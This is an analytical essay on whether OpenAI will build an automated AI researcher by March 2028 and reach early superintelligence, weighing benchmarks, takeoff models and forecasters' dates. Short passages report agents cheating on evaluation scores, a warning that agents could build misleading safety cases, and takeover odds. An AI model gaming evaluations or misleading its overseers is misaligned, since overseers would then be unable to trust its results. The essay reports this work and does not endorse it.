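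If Claude sped up only the 26% of the work it leads, the whole would go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, even if Claude did its share instantly. For the speed to double, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people lead, unless one of the two estimates is wrong. Much of the current acceleration would then come from people working with very good assistants, which is the kind of achievement OpenAI wanted from its intern.

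### When agents can test their own ideas

The clearest example of agents doing research themselves is an AI safety experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each one, an agent had to propose a training method and training data, test them, and improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities.

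The agents found effective methods for all ten. Anthropic reports that on deception they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent that had only learned to exploit the benchmarks would probably have failed these extra tests.

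The result of 85 against 20 is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment compared the average idea from 28 experienced researchers with the agents' best ideas after repeated testing. Selection alone gives the agents an advantage. The best of 20 ideas drawn from a single pool will on average be almost two standard deviations better than the pool's mean. A fairer contest would let the researchers test and revise their ideas with the same computing power.

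That objection weakens the claim that agents have better ideas than researchers much more than the claim that they can do useful research. It matters little to a laboratory whether a working method came from insight or from a hundred inexpensive experiments. Agents can run those experiments day and night, so they may not need good judgment about which ideas to try when tests are quick and reliable.

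But before the agents started, people had decided that the ten failures were worth fixing, and the benchmarks gave a score for success. Many important questions in AI research have no such score, and an automated project with a badly chosen measure can go in the wrong direction for a long time. Results from a small experiment may also not hold for a much larger model, and testing at full size is too expensive to repeat a hundred times.

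### Choosing questions and judging results

Research taste is the ability to tell which questions are worth asking and which approaches will work before anyone has tried them. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested one part of it with *TASTE*, a benchmark in which a model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert judgement 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

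The human figure shows that good researchers often disagree, so nobody should expect a model to reach 100%. The benchmark also has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so the best model's result is only borderline distinguishable from guesswork. It was also the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely.

In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. They scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which may just be bad luck with so few pairs. The lack of improvement is more troubling, because these models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding. If general progress also improved taste, they should have scored higher.

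*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the same ability in a different way. It gives a model the research literature up to 2025, has it write proposals, and measures how closely they match what researchers in that field published in 2026. Across six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches the researchers pursued.

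An original scientist could also fail this test, since a brilliant idea may be one that nobody else had. Experts therefore reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models were mostly finding weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. However, the reviewers were comparing untested proposals with completed work, and they could have been wrong about what would succeed.

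Models also struggle to design the tests that a project needs. METR asked models to create new evaluations of AI, a job its own researchers do, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluation design has improved: METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so there is no doubling time for judgement to extend to March 2028.

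Models look more promising on smaller research decisions. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose quickly, from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. The article describes the test both as picking a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgement, and the first would be a much greater achievement. A researcher usually finds out within hours or days whether a next step was sensible, but may need a year to find out whether a whole proposal was a good idea. A company can therefore collect many examples of next steps to train on.

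An automated researcher could compensate for poor taste by trying many more ideas than people can, as the agents did in the safety experiment, but only if it could recognise the good results. Checking results can take a lot of work. At METR, staff search for runs in which an agent gained its score by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before the results are settled. A laboratory that removed people from its projects would have to give this work to other agents, whose errors may resemble those of the agents they were checking.

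*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could be catastrophic in safety research. Agents might assemble a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Errors in capabilities research are easier to catch, because the laboratory will eventually find out whether a new training method produces a better model. OpenAI's September description of the automated researcher covers both deep learning and alignment, and the alignment work is likely to need human judges for longer.

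### OpenAI's own thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI had written criteria for automated research before it set the March 2028 goal. Its Preparedness Framework, which describes the safeguards it will require as its models become more dangerous, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

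"High" resembles the intern goal but is stricter in one respect, because it depends on how much researchers gain, whereas an intern only has to complete certain tasks. The best public evidence on the gain is the factor of about 1.7 implied by OpenAI's November survey. A good engineer for every researcher would at most double a team's capacity, and probably add less because coordination takes time. By that rough comparison, OpenAI's agents are close to "High" or already past it. However, the survey compared working with and without agents in 2026, so it provides little evidence about the gain over the 2024 baseline that the threshold requires.

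"Critical" is much further away. Its second test requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, whereas METR estimates Anthropic's progress at about twice the rate of a slightly later period, with a range that extends to three times. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work to make research five times faster, even if it did its share instantly. Much of that 80% would have to come from the planning and judging that people still do, or from time spent waiting for experiments.

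The March 2028 goal falls between these two thresholds. A system that delivered large projects as well as a competent human researcher would meet the goal without being superhuman, and it might not speed up research fivefold if chips were scarce. OpenAI could therefore meet the goal without crossing its most serious safety threshold. The framework is more useful than the goal in one way, because OpenAI can't easily reinterpret "a fifth of the time", although it can still choose what counts as a generation of models.

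### Which parts of the goal are on course

The length of tasks that agents can complete is on course when a computer can check the result. If METR's trend holds at either rate, agents should be able to do several weeks of well-specified work about half the time before March 2028, and OpenAI's mathematical results suggest that they can already do more than that in some fields. On ordinary research work at OpenAI, agents seem likely to reach the same milestone late and to become reliable later still. To finish a month-long project without help, an agent needs much better than even odds at every stage, but in October the tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's own work were only about 15 minutes long.

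Agents are also on course to run experiments and improve a method against a fixed measure, and in the safety experiment they have arguably reached that goal. They are not on course to choose the research questions. On the public tests of research taste, the best models score somewhere between guessing and a human expert, with no clear improvement between generations. Sixteen months is a long time at the current pace, and a company with thousands of researchers' decisions to learn from might improve this skill rapidly once it concentrates on it, but nobody has yet shown a trend that would reach the goal by March 2028.

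OpenAI is therefore likely to meet the goal as it described it in June and September 2026, with AI doing a large share of the research under human supervision. The October 2025 goal was a system that delivers larger projects by itself. The chance of meeting that goal by March 2028 is closer to even if a three-week project with a clear measure of success counts as "larger". If "larger" means six months of open-ended work, in which the system must decide what to try and whether it has worked, present evidence suggests that OpenAI will meet the goal after March 2028.

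## Testing whether the goals and the superintelligence forecast fit together

Two years after Altman's New Delhi speech is 19 February 2028, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher. He thought data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, nine months after that deadline. These dates leave very little time between a system that can deliver a large research project and one that deserves to be called superintelligent.

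The dates could fit in three ways. Automated research might speed up progress so much that superintelligence follows within months. Superintelligence might arrive without OpenAI's automated researcher. Or an "early version" of superintelligence might be little more than the automated researcher with a different name.

### How much progress nine months could hold

Suppose AI research runs *m* times as fast as before from the end of March 2028. The rest of 2028 would then yield 0.75 × *m* years of progress at the old rate, which is 3 years if *m* is 4 and 7.5 years if *m* is 10. The table shows when superintelligence would arrive for different gaps between it and the automated researcher.

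| Gap, in years of progress at the old rate | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2028 | June 2028 | May 2028 |
| 3 | September 2029 | December 2028 | July 2028 |
| 7.5 | December 2031 | February 2030 | December 2028 |
| 10 | March 2033 | September 2030 | March 2029 |

All these dates depend on OpenAI meeting its deadline. If the automated researcher came nine months late, it would not lead to superintelligence in 2028 for any value of *m*.

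The "old rate" needs a definition, because research has already sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. If OpenAI's are too, the column for *m* = 2 describes the current rate, which doesn't require an automated researcher, and reaching *m* = 4 would take only one more doubling.

Nobody has measured the gap in years, but METR's time horizons give some sense of scale. At the faster of its two rates, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about 8.4 times in three years, growing by a factor of about 330. A system that could just manage six months of one person's work would progress to projects of more than 150 person-years. At that rate, three years would be more than enough to close the gap on well-specified tasks with checkable results.

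Superintelligence also has to beat the best people at work where results are hard to check, and multiplying the rate of progress helps much less there. Public tests of research taste show no clear improvement from one generation of models to the next. If judgement is improving at a rate close to zero, a rate four or ten times higher would still be very low.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, accepts part of this point. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agreed with a sceptical reader that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In a debate published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said he expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all the research. That could happen if the limitations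 are ordinary research problems that a faster laboratory would solve sooner, but it would take longer if models can learn judgement only from projects that take months to succeed or fail.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The argument for a large *m* starts from the fact that AI research makes software more efficient. A laboratory can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips, and they find the next improvement sooner. If this loop keeps getting faster, it leads to a software intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress without additional hardware.

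Whether the loop gets faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For example, AI researchers might need four months to double the efficiency of their software, which then gives the laboratory twice as much research labour. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, they finish it in three months, and the one after that in two and a quarter. If it takes three times as much work, they need six months and then nine, so progress slows and the explosion ends. With no other constraint, the loop accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

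Over nine months, this compounding makes only a modest difference. The accelerating laboratory in the example would achieve almost three doublings, compared with two and a quarter at a constant speed. Altman's dates therefore depend mainly on how much faster research becomes as soon as the automated researcher starts work.

Computing power limits that first jump, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and thinking faster does not give them more chips. Cotra estimates the effect in two steps. First, AI capabilities depend on training compute and software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Second, software progress depends on research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute is not growing any faster, research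 labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software.

Cotra calculates this only for a doubling. The table extends the method to larger values of *m*. It assumes that software accounted for between half and two thirds of past progress, which reproduces the range of 2.5 to 3.

| Overall speed-up *m* | Required speed-up in software progress | Required speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|
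| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 4 | 5.5 to 7 times | 30 to 49 times |
| 10 | 14.5 to 19 times | 210 to 361 times |

A tenfold speed-up in labour gets more done than a tenfold increase in staff, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares the speed-up to a laboratory where researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. An AI researcher that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked all 168 hours of the week would have 42 times a person's working time, which is within the range for *m* = 4. For *m* = 10, it would have to think 50 to 86 times as fast as a person.

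A fourfold speed-up is plausible if the AI can do every part of the work as well as people do. If people still have to choose the questions and check the results, their work soon limits the overall speed-up, as Amdahl's law implies. Diminishing returns mean that labour has to speed up even more to produce the same rate of progress. Cotra thinks labour at Anthropic may now have to speed up about tenfold just to keep progress at twice the old rate. In informal surveys, the company's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

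The equal weighting of labour and compute is a guess. If experiments matter more than labour, even very fast researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results. OpenAI could not quickly buy enough compute to solve this problem. Its computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, or 2.8-fold over nine months, and the old rate of progress already depended on similar growth.

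A shortage of chips can also make progress slow down when it would otherwise accelerate. In the earlier example, each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last. If labour and chips are weighted equally and the supply of chips is fixed, twice the labour makes research only 1.4 times as fast, so the second doubling takes slightly longer than the first. However, more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need, though it helps less with experiments that have to run at full size to be informative.

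### Published estimates of the lag

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates the combined effect. Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, studies the transition to very advanced AI. It put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power have recently achieved together in a year, but in this scenario all of it comes from software. Progress would be faster if computing power were growing too.

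Forethought produced these percentages by running a simulation many times, drawing the parameter values at random from wide ranges. One parameter is how much more efficient software could become before it reached a practical limit. Its range is six to sixteen factors of ten, equivalent to six to sixteen years of progress at the recent rate. One author conceded on LessWrong that this range was especially speculative and should be wider. Widening it would affect the chance of a very dramatic explosion, but three years of progress would use up only half of even the lowest estimate, so such limits are unlikely to determine what happens in nine months.

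Forethought's result is fairly favourable to Altman's dates, but its simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research, which is a higher standard than delivering large projects. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) gives one definition of full automation as the point when a leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Her "adequacy" milestone is much lower, requiring only that AI could just barely make progress without any people. She warns that the choice of definition can easily double or triple a forecaster's median estimate when the milestone seems only a few years away.

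OpenAI could meet the goal it set in October 2025 at any point between those two milestones. An AI might complete a six-month project by itself while OpenAI still depended on people to decide which projects were worth doing. In that case, the period Forethought estimates would not have begun by March 2028.

Even ignoring this difference, the odds are not good. OpenAI has around a 50% chance of meeting the October goal on time if a fairly easy project counts. Multiplying that by Forethought's 60% gives a 30% chance of three years of progress within a year of the deadline. If there is also a 50% chance that three years of progress is enough, the overall chance falls to 15%. An automated researcher that arrived early would improve these odds.

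The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path into more stages. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with an automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give it up. A later stage is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. Altman's "early versions" could fall well short of that standard.

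*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the group's model. The earlier version had applied each software improvement immediately, but in practice a laboratory has to train a new AI model to benefit from many of them. Adding the training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely. The correction is important for a window as short as nine months. If each run took three months, the window would allow only three generations, however quickly the AI researchers had ideas.

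Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusted for sequential steps that the model might omit. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a six-month minimum for the stage from automated coder to expert-level AI. Eli Lifland adjusted in the other direction, mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing.

The AI Futures Project also published a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, roughly his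 lower bound, the date moves to 2030.

By that calculation, fully automated coding would arrive about two months after OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher. But in November the group moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. This milestone is more demanding than OpenAI's, yet they expect it three to fifteen months before OpenAI's deadline.

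If they are right, the dates mostly fit together. Automated research would have up to a little over a year to produce early superintelligence by February 2028, and one to two years to produce it by the end of 2028.

Their update depends heavily on METR's finding, which has a wide margin of error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 with models from other laboratories included. By Cotra's method, a speed-up of 1.4 requires research labour to be only about three times as productive, rather than six to nine times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

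METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published nine days before Altman's speech, gives a later date using a much simpler model, with 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. It criticises the larger model for being extremely sensitive to whether time horizons are assumed to grow faster than exponentially, which could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project made a similar criticism of its own method in August and added two other methods, based on uplift and on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters chose the inputs for each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent groups.

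If AI research is not almost fully automated until 2032, full automation cannot produce superintelligence in 2028. However, METR's simpler model predates METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, and including that evidence would probably make the date earlier than 2032.

### Superintelligence without OpenAI's automated researcher

Progress before March 2028 might be enough without full automation. If AI keeps improving twice as fast as before, the two years after Altman's speech will contain four years of progress at the old rate. That is more than a fully automated laboratory with *m* = 4 would add in the last nine months of 2028. METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, gives 2.6 to 6 years of progress.

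AI research is intellectual work, so an AI well beyond the best people at most intellectual work could almost certainly carry out a large research project. OpenAI would therefore have its automated researcher no later than superintelligence. Superintelligence could arrive first only if it were very uneven, far above people in some fields but still unable to run a machine learning research project.

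Progress in mathematics suggests that such unevenness is possible. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that AI struggled with high-school competitions in 2024 but in 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward each. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Such an AI would pass Altman's test of making discoveries that people could not make alone, even if it could not choose a research direction.

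The automated researcher could also come from another company, since Altman's forecast wasn't limited to OpenAI as the March 2028 goal is. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz reports that Todd projected Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considered near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Superintelligence could then arrive by the end of 2028 even if OpenAI missed its own goal. Todd's dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because companies hand over the easiest work first.

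Better hardware is a much slower route. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a software feedback loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or chip production. Both hardware loops require companies to build and equip factories, which takes years. Halstead thinks automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so these loops could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but they could hardly explain a 2028 date.

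### If the automated researcher is the early version

Altman may have had the automated researcher in mind. If OpenAI could run thousands of copies of a system that delivers large research projects, day and night, the system could do things no person can. He could reasonably call it an early version of superintelligence even if it were worse than a good scientist at choosing problems. On this reading, the gap is close to zero, and "a couple of years" is easily vague enough to cover the six weeks between February and the end of March 2028.

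This reading fits OpenAI's other statements best. When Pachocki announced the March 2028 goal, he said only that superintelligence, by a demanding definition, was possibly less than a decade away. He may have expected it sooner, but if he had been confident that it would follow the automated researcher within months, he would probably have mentioned a date much closer to 2028.

In November 2025, OpenAI forecast "more significant discoveries" for "2028 and beyond", which would also be an oddly modest description of a year in which it expected AI to surpass the best scientists. In June 2026, after the New Delhi speech, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they had expected a system far beyond human researchers by February, they would have had little reason to expect it to do only a fraction of the work in March.

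There is some evidence against this reading. Altman called the early systems versions of "true superintelligence", which is an odd phrase for a system at about the level of a competent researcher. He also tied the forecast to a claim that data centres would soon hold most of the world's intellectual capacity. That claim is easier to believe if each system is better than a person, although enough copies of a competent one would also make it true. OpenAI's public plans may also be more cautious than what Altman believes.

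The rapid takeoff remains possible, but OpenAI would need to meet its goal on time with a system that removes people from nearly all the research, and then speed up progress at least fourfold with roughly the chips it already had. The weaker reading requires none of this and makes the forecast consistent with the goals, but it also makes the forecast less dramatic. On that reading, Altman was repeating the due date for the automated researcher and giving the system a more impressive name.

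### Dates from outside OpenAI

Several forecasters outside OpenAI revised their dates in November 2026. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Earlier that year, he had moved his median estimate for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

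Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

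Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he gave a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
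| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research fully automated | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best AI researchers | within a couple of years |
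| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | one in three within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | median of 2040 |

Compared with most of the November estimates, OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 no longer looks ambitious, and Altman's forecast looks less unusual. He said early superintelligence "may" be a couple of years away, and even Erdil's 20% is high enough to justify "may". If Altman meant that it was more likely than not, Kokotajlo's estimate supports him but Erdil's does not.

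The November forecasts are not fully independent of one another. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the revisions by the AI Futures Project and Christiano as prominent reactions to METR's report, and Patel's essay also cites the report as evidence. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several of these dates would probably move later together. Many of the forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they can, so they are not straightforward predictions of when the milestones will arrive.

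Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether the feedback loop would work with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. An explosion would require AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use the same resources, for a total gain of many factors of ten. Erdil does not think there is enough evidence to be confident of that. METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle the disagreement, because a single doubling is a small part of that gain and Anthropic's supply of chips was growing at the same time.

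People also disagree about whether AI research resembles the work that AI already does well. Patel argues that it does, even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which training method gives a better model, and it can find out by experiment. Persistent agents that connect ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore make a lot of progress without deep new theory.

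In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object that most evaluations of AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. They see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their own first tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. A paper has to pose a worthwhile question and defend an answer to it. A researcher must do the same before using a data centre for a month on one idea, so the rejections are relevant even if, as Patel could argue, a laboratory needs only better models and not publishable papers.

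The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks where a computer can verify the answer. On TASTE, where experts judged the proposals, newer models scored near chance. If both results hold up, AI may soon be good at choosing among ideas it can test quickly, while people remain much better at choosing among ideas that take months to test.

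Kapoor and colleagues give no date for superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. Altman's first claim could still be true, since a laboratory can have a superintelligent system that few people use. Slow adoption matters more for the value of the "intellectual capacity" in his second claim. For example, even if millions of AI researchers in a data centre could propose new drugs in an afternoon, patients would still wait years for the clinical trials.

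## Scoring the earlier predictions and weighing the interests behind them

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2028 yet, but Altman and OpenAI also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. Their accuracy is some guide to how much weight the 2028 forecasts deserve.

Scoring a prediction requires a deadline, an outcome that outsiders can check, and a judgement of whether it happened and how early or late. Altman often says that something "may" happen, which a strict reader could never mark wrong, so each prediction in the table is scored as if he had said it would happen. This overstates both his errors and his successes. Where he predicted two things in one sentence, each has its own row.

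| Prediction | Due | Can outsiders check it? | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, by Altman's first date | 2025 | no agreed test | missed | late |
| The first AI agents "join the workforce" | 2025 | loosely | met | on time |
| Agents "materially change the output of companies" | 2025 | partly | missed | at least several months late |
| Research intern | September 2026 | only through OpenAI's data | probably met | about on time |
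| Systems with novel insights | 2026 | yes | met | by May 2026 |
| "Very small discoveries" | 2026 | yes | met and far exceeded | by May 2026 |
| "More significant discoveries" | "2028 and beyond" | yes, in mathematics | met in mathematics | over 15 months early |
| Superalignment | July 2027 | no agreed test | abandoned | dropped in May 2024 |

Altman missed his 2025 date for AGI by his own account, since he said in early 2026 that AGI still needed more breakthroughs.

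### Agents in the workforce

Altman wrote in an essay that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dates the essay to 6 January 2025.

By June, Altman was treating the first half of the prediction as done, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". That fairly describes coding agents such as Codex, and "first" is an easy standard, since a few companies using a few agents would meet it. But he no longer mentioned the output of companies, the half an employer would care about.

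OpenAI's own figures are the best evidence that the second half of the prediction failed. Its researchers had better access to agents than any customer, yet until about June 2026 the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. If agents had materially changed what ordinary companies produced in 2025, the change would probably have appeared at OpenAI first. The figures cover only OpenAI's research organisation, and some software companies may have moved faster.

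AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the whole prediction as missed. By August the site had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The 20% success rate is a poor guide to AI forecasts in general, because the site aims to log "the loudest public predictions" and these tend to be extreme.

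### Discoveries in 2026

*The Gentle Singularity* also said that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Five months later, OpenAI forecast very small discoveries in 2026. A single result fulfilled both predictions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science, which is more than one would expect of a very small discovery.

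The pace then increased sharply. OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August and began training a new model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, and that the speed surprised the company's mathematicians.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced results on about one in eleven. Mathematicians had left these problems open, so that rate is more impressive than it would be for routine work. The average result took only about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription, according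 to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts took about as much, OpenAI used the equivalent of some 32 hours of such thinking for each problem with a published result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on its construction. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the true rate is probably higher because one day is very little time to find mistakes. OpenAI included versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to read the rest. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that those advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

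### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most important result had come a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a Lean version that confirms it. The proof shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and spins faster until its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI so far "by a significant margin".

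This result was much more expensive. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing and ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, or at most about 100 years of combined running time. Pachocki had said in October 2025 that breakthroughs would justify using entire data centres, and the proof is early evidence for his view.

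A dispute over credit bears on how novel the insight was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Codex and Anthropic's Claude. According to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

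If the pair's drafts did reach the training data, some of the insight may be theirs, which would weaken the Navier–Stokes result as evidence of what the model can do alone. The score would not change, because the unit-distance disproof came in May and the October release covers hundreds of unrelated problems.

### Whether the 2028 forecast came true early

OpenAI's "very small" forecast for 2026 underestimated its own models by a wide margin, even though the company had much better information than most forecasters. Its researchers were no better at predicting the result a few days ahead. The Pioneer quotes Noam Brown on the attempt at all six remaining Millennium problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

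OpenAI forecast "more significant discoveries" for "2028 and beyond". On a literal reading, the Navier–Stokes proof fulfilled that forecast in September 2026, ten months after OpenAI issued it. The start of 2028 was almost 26 months after the forecast.

The nearest thing to a discovery about nature was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, one of three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force. Nobody had proved that the quantum version made mathematical sense in four dimensions. One could object that a proof isn't what most people mean by a discovery.

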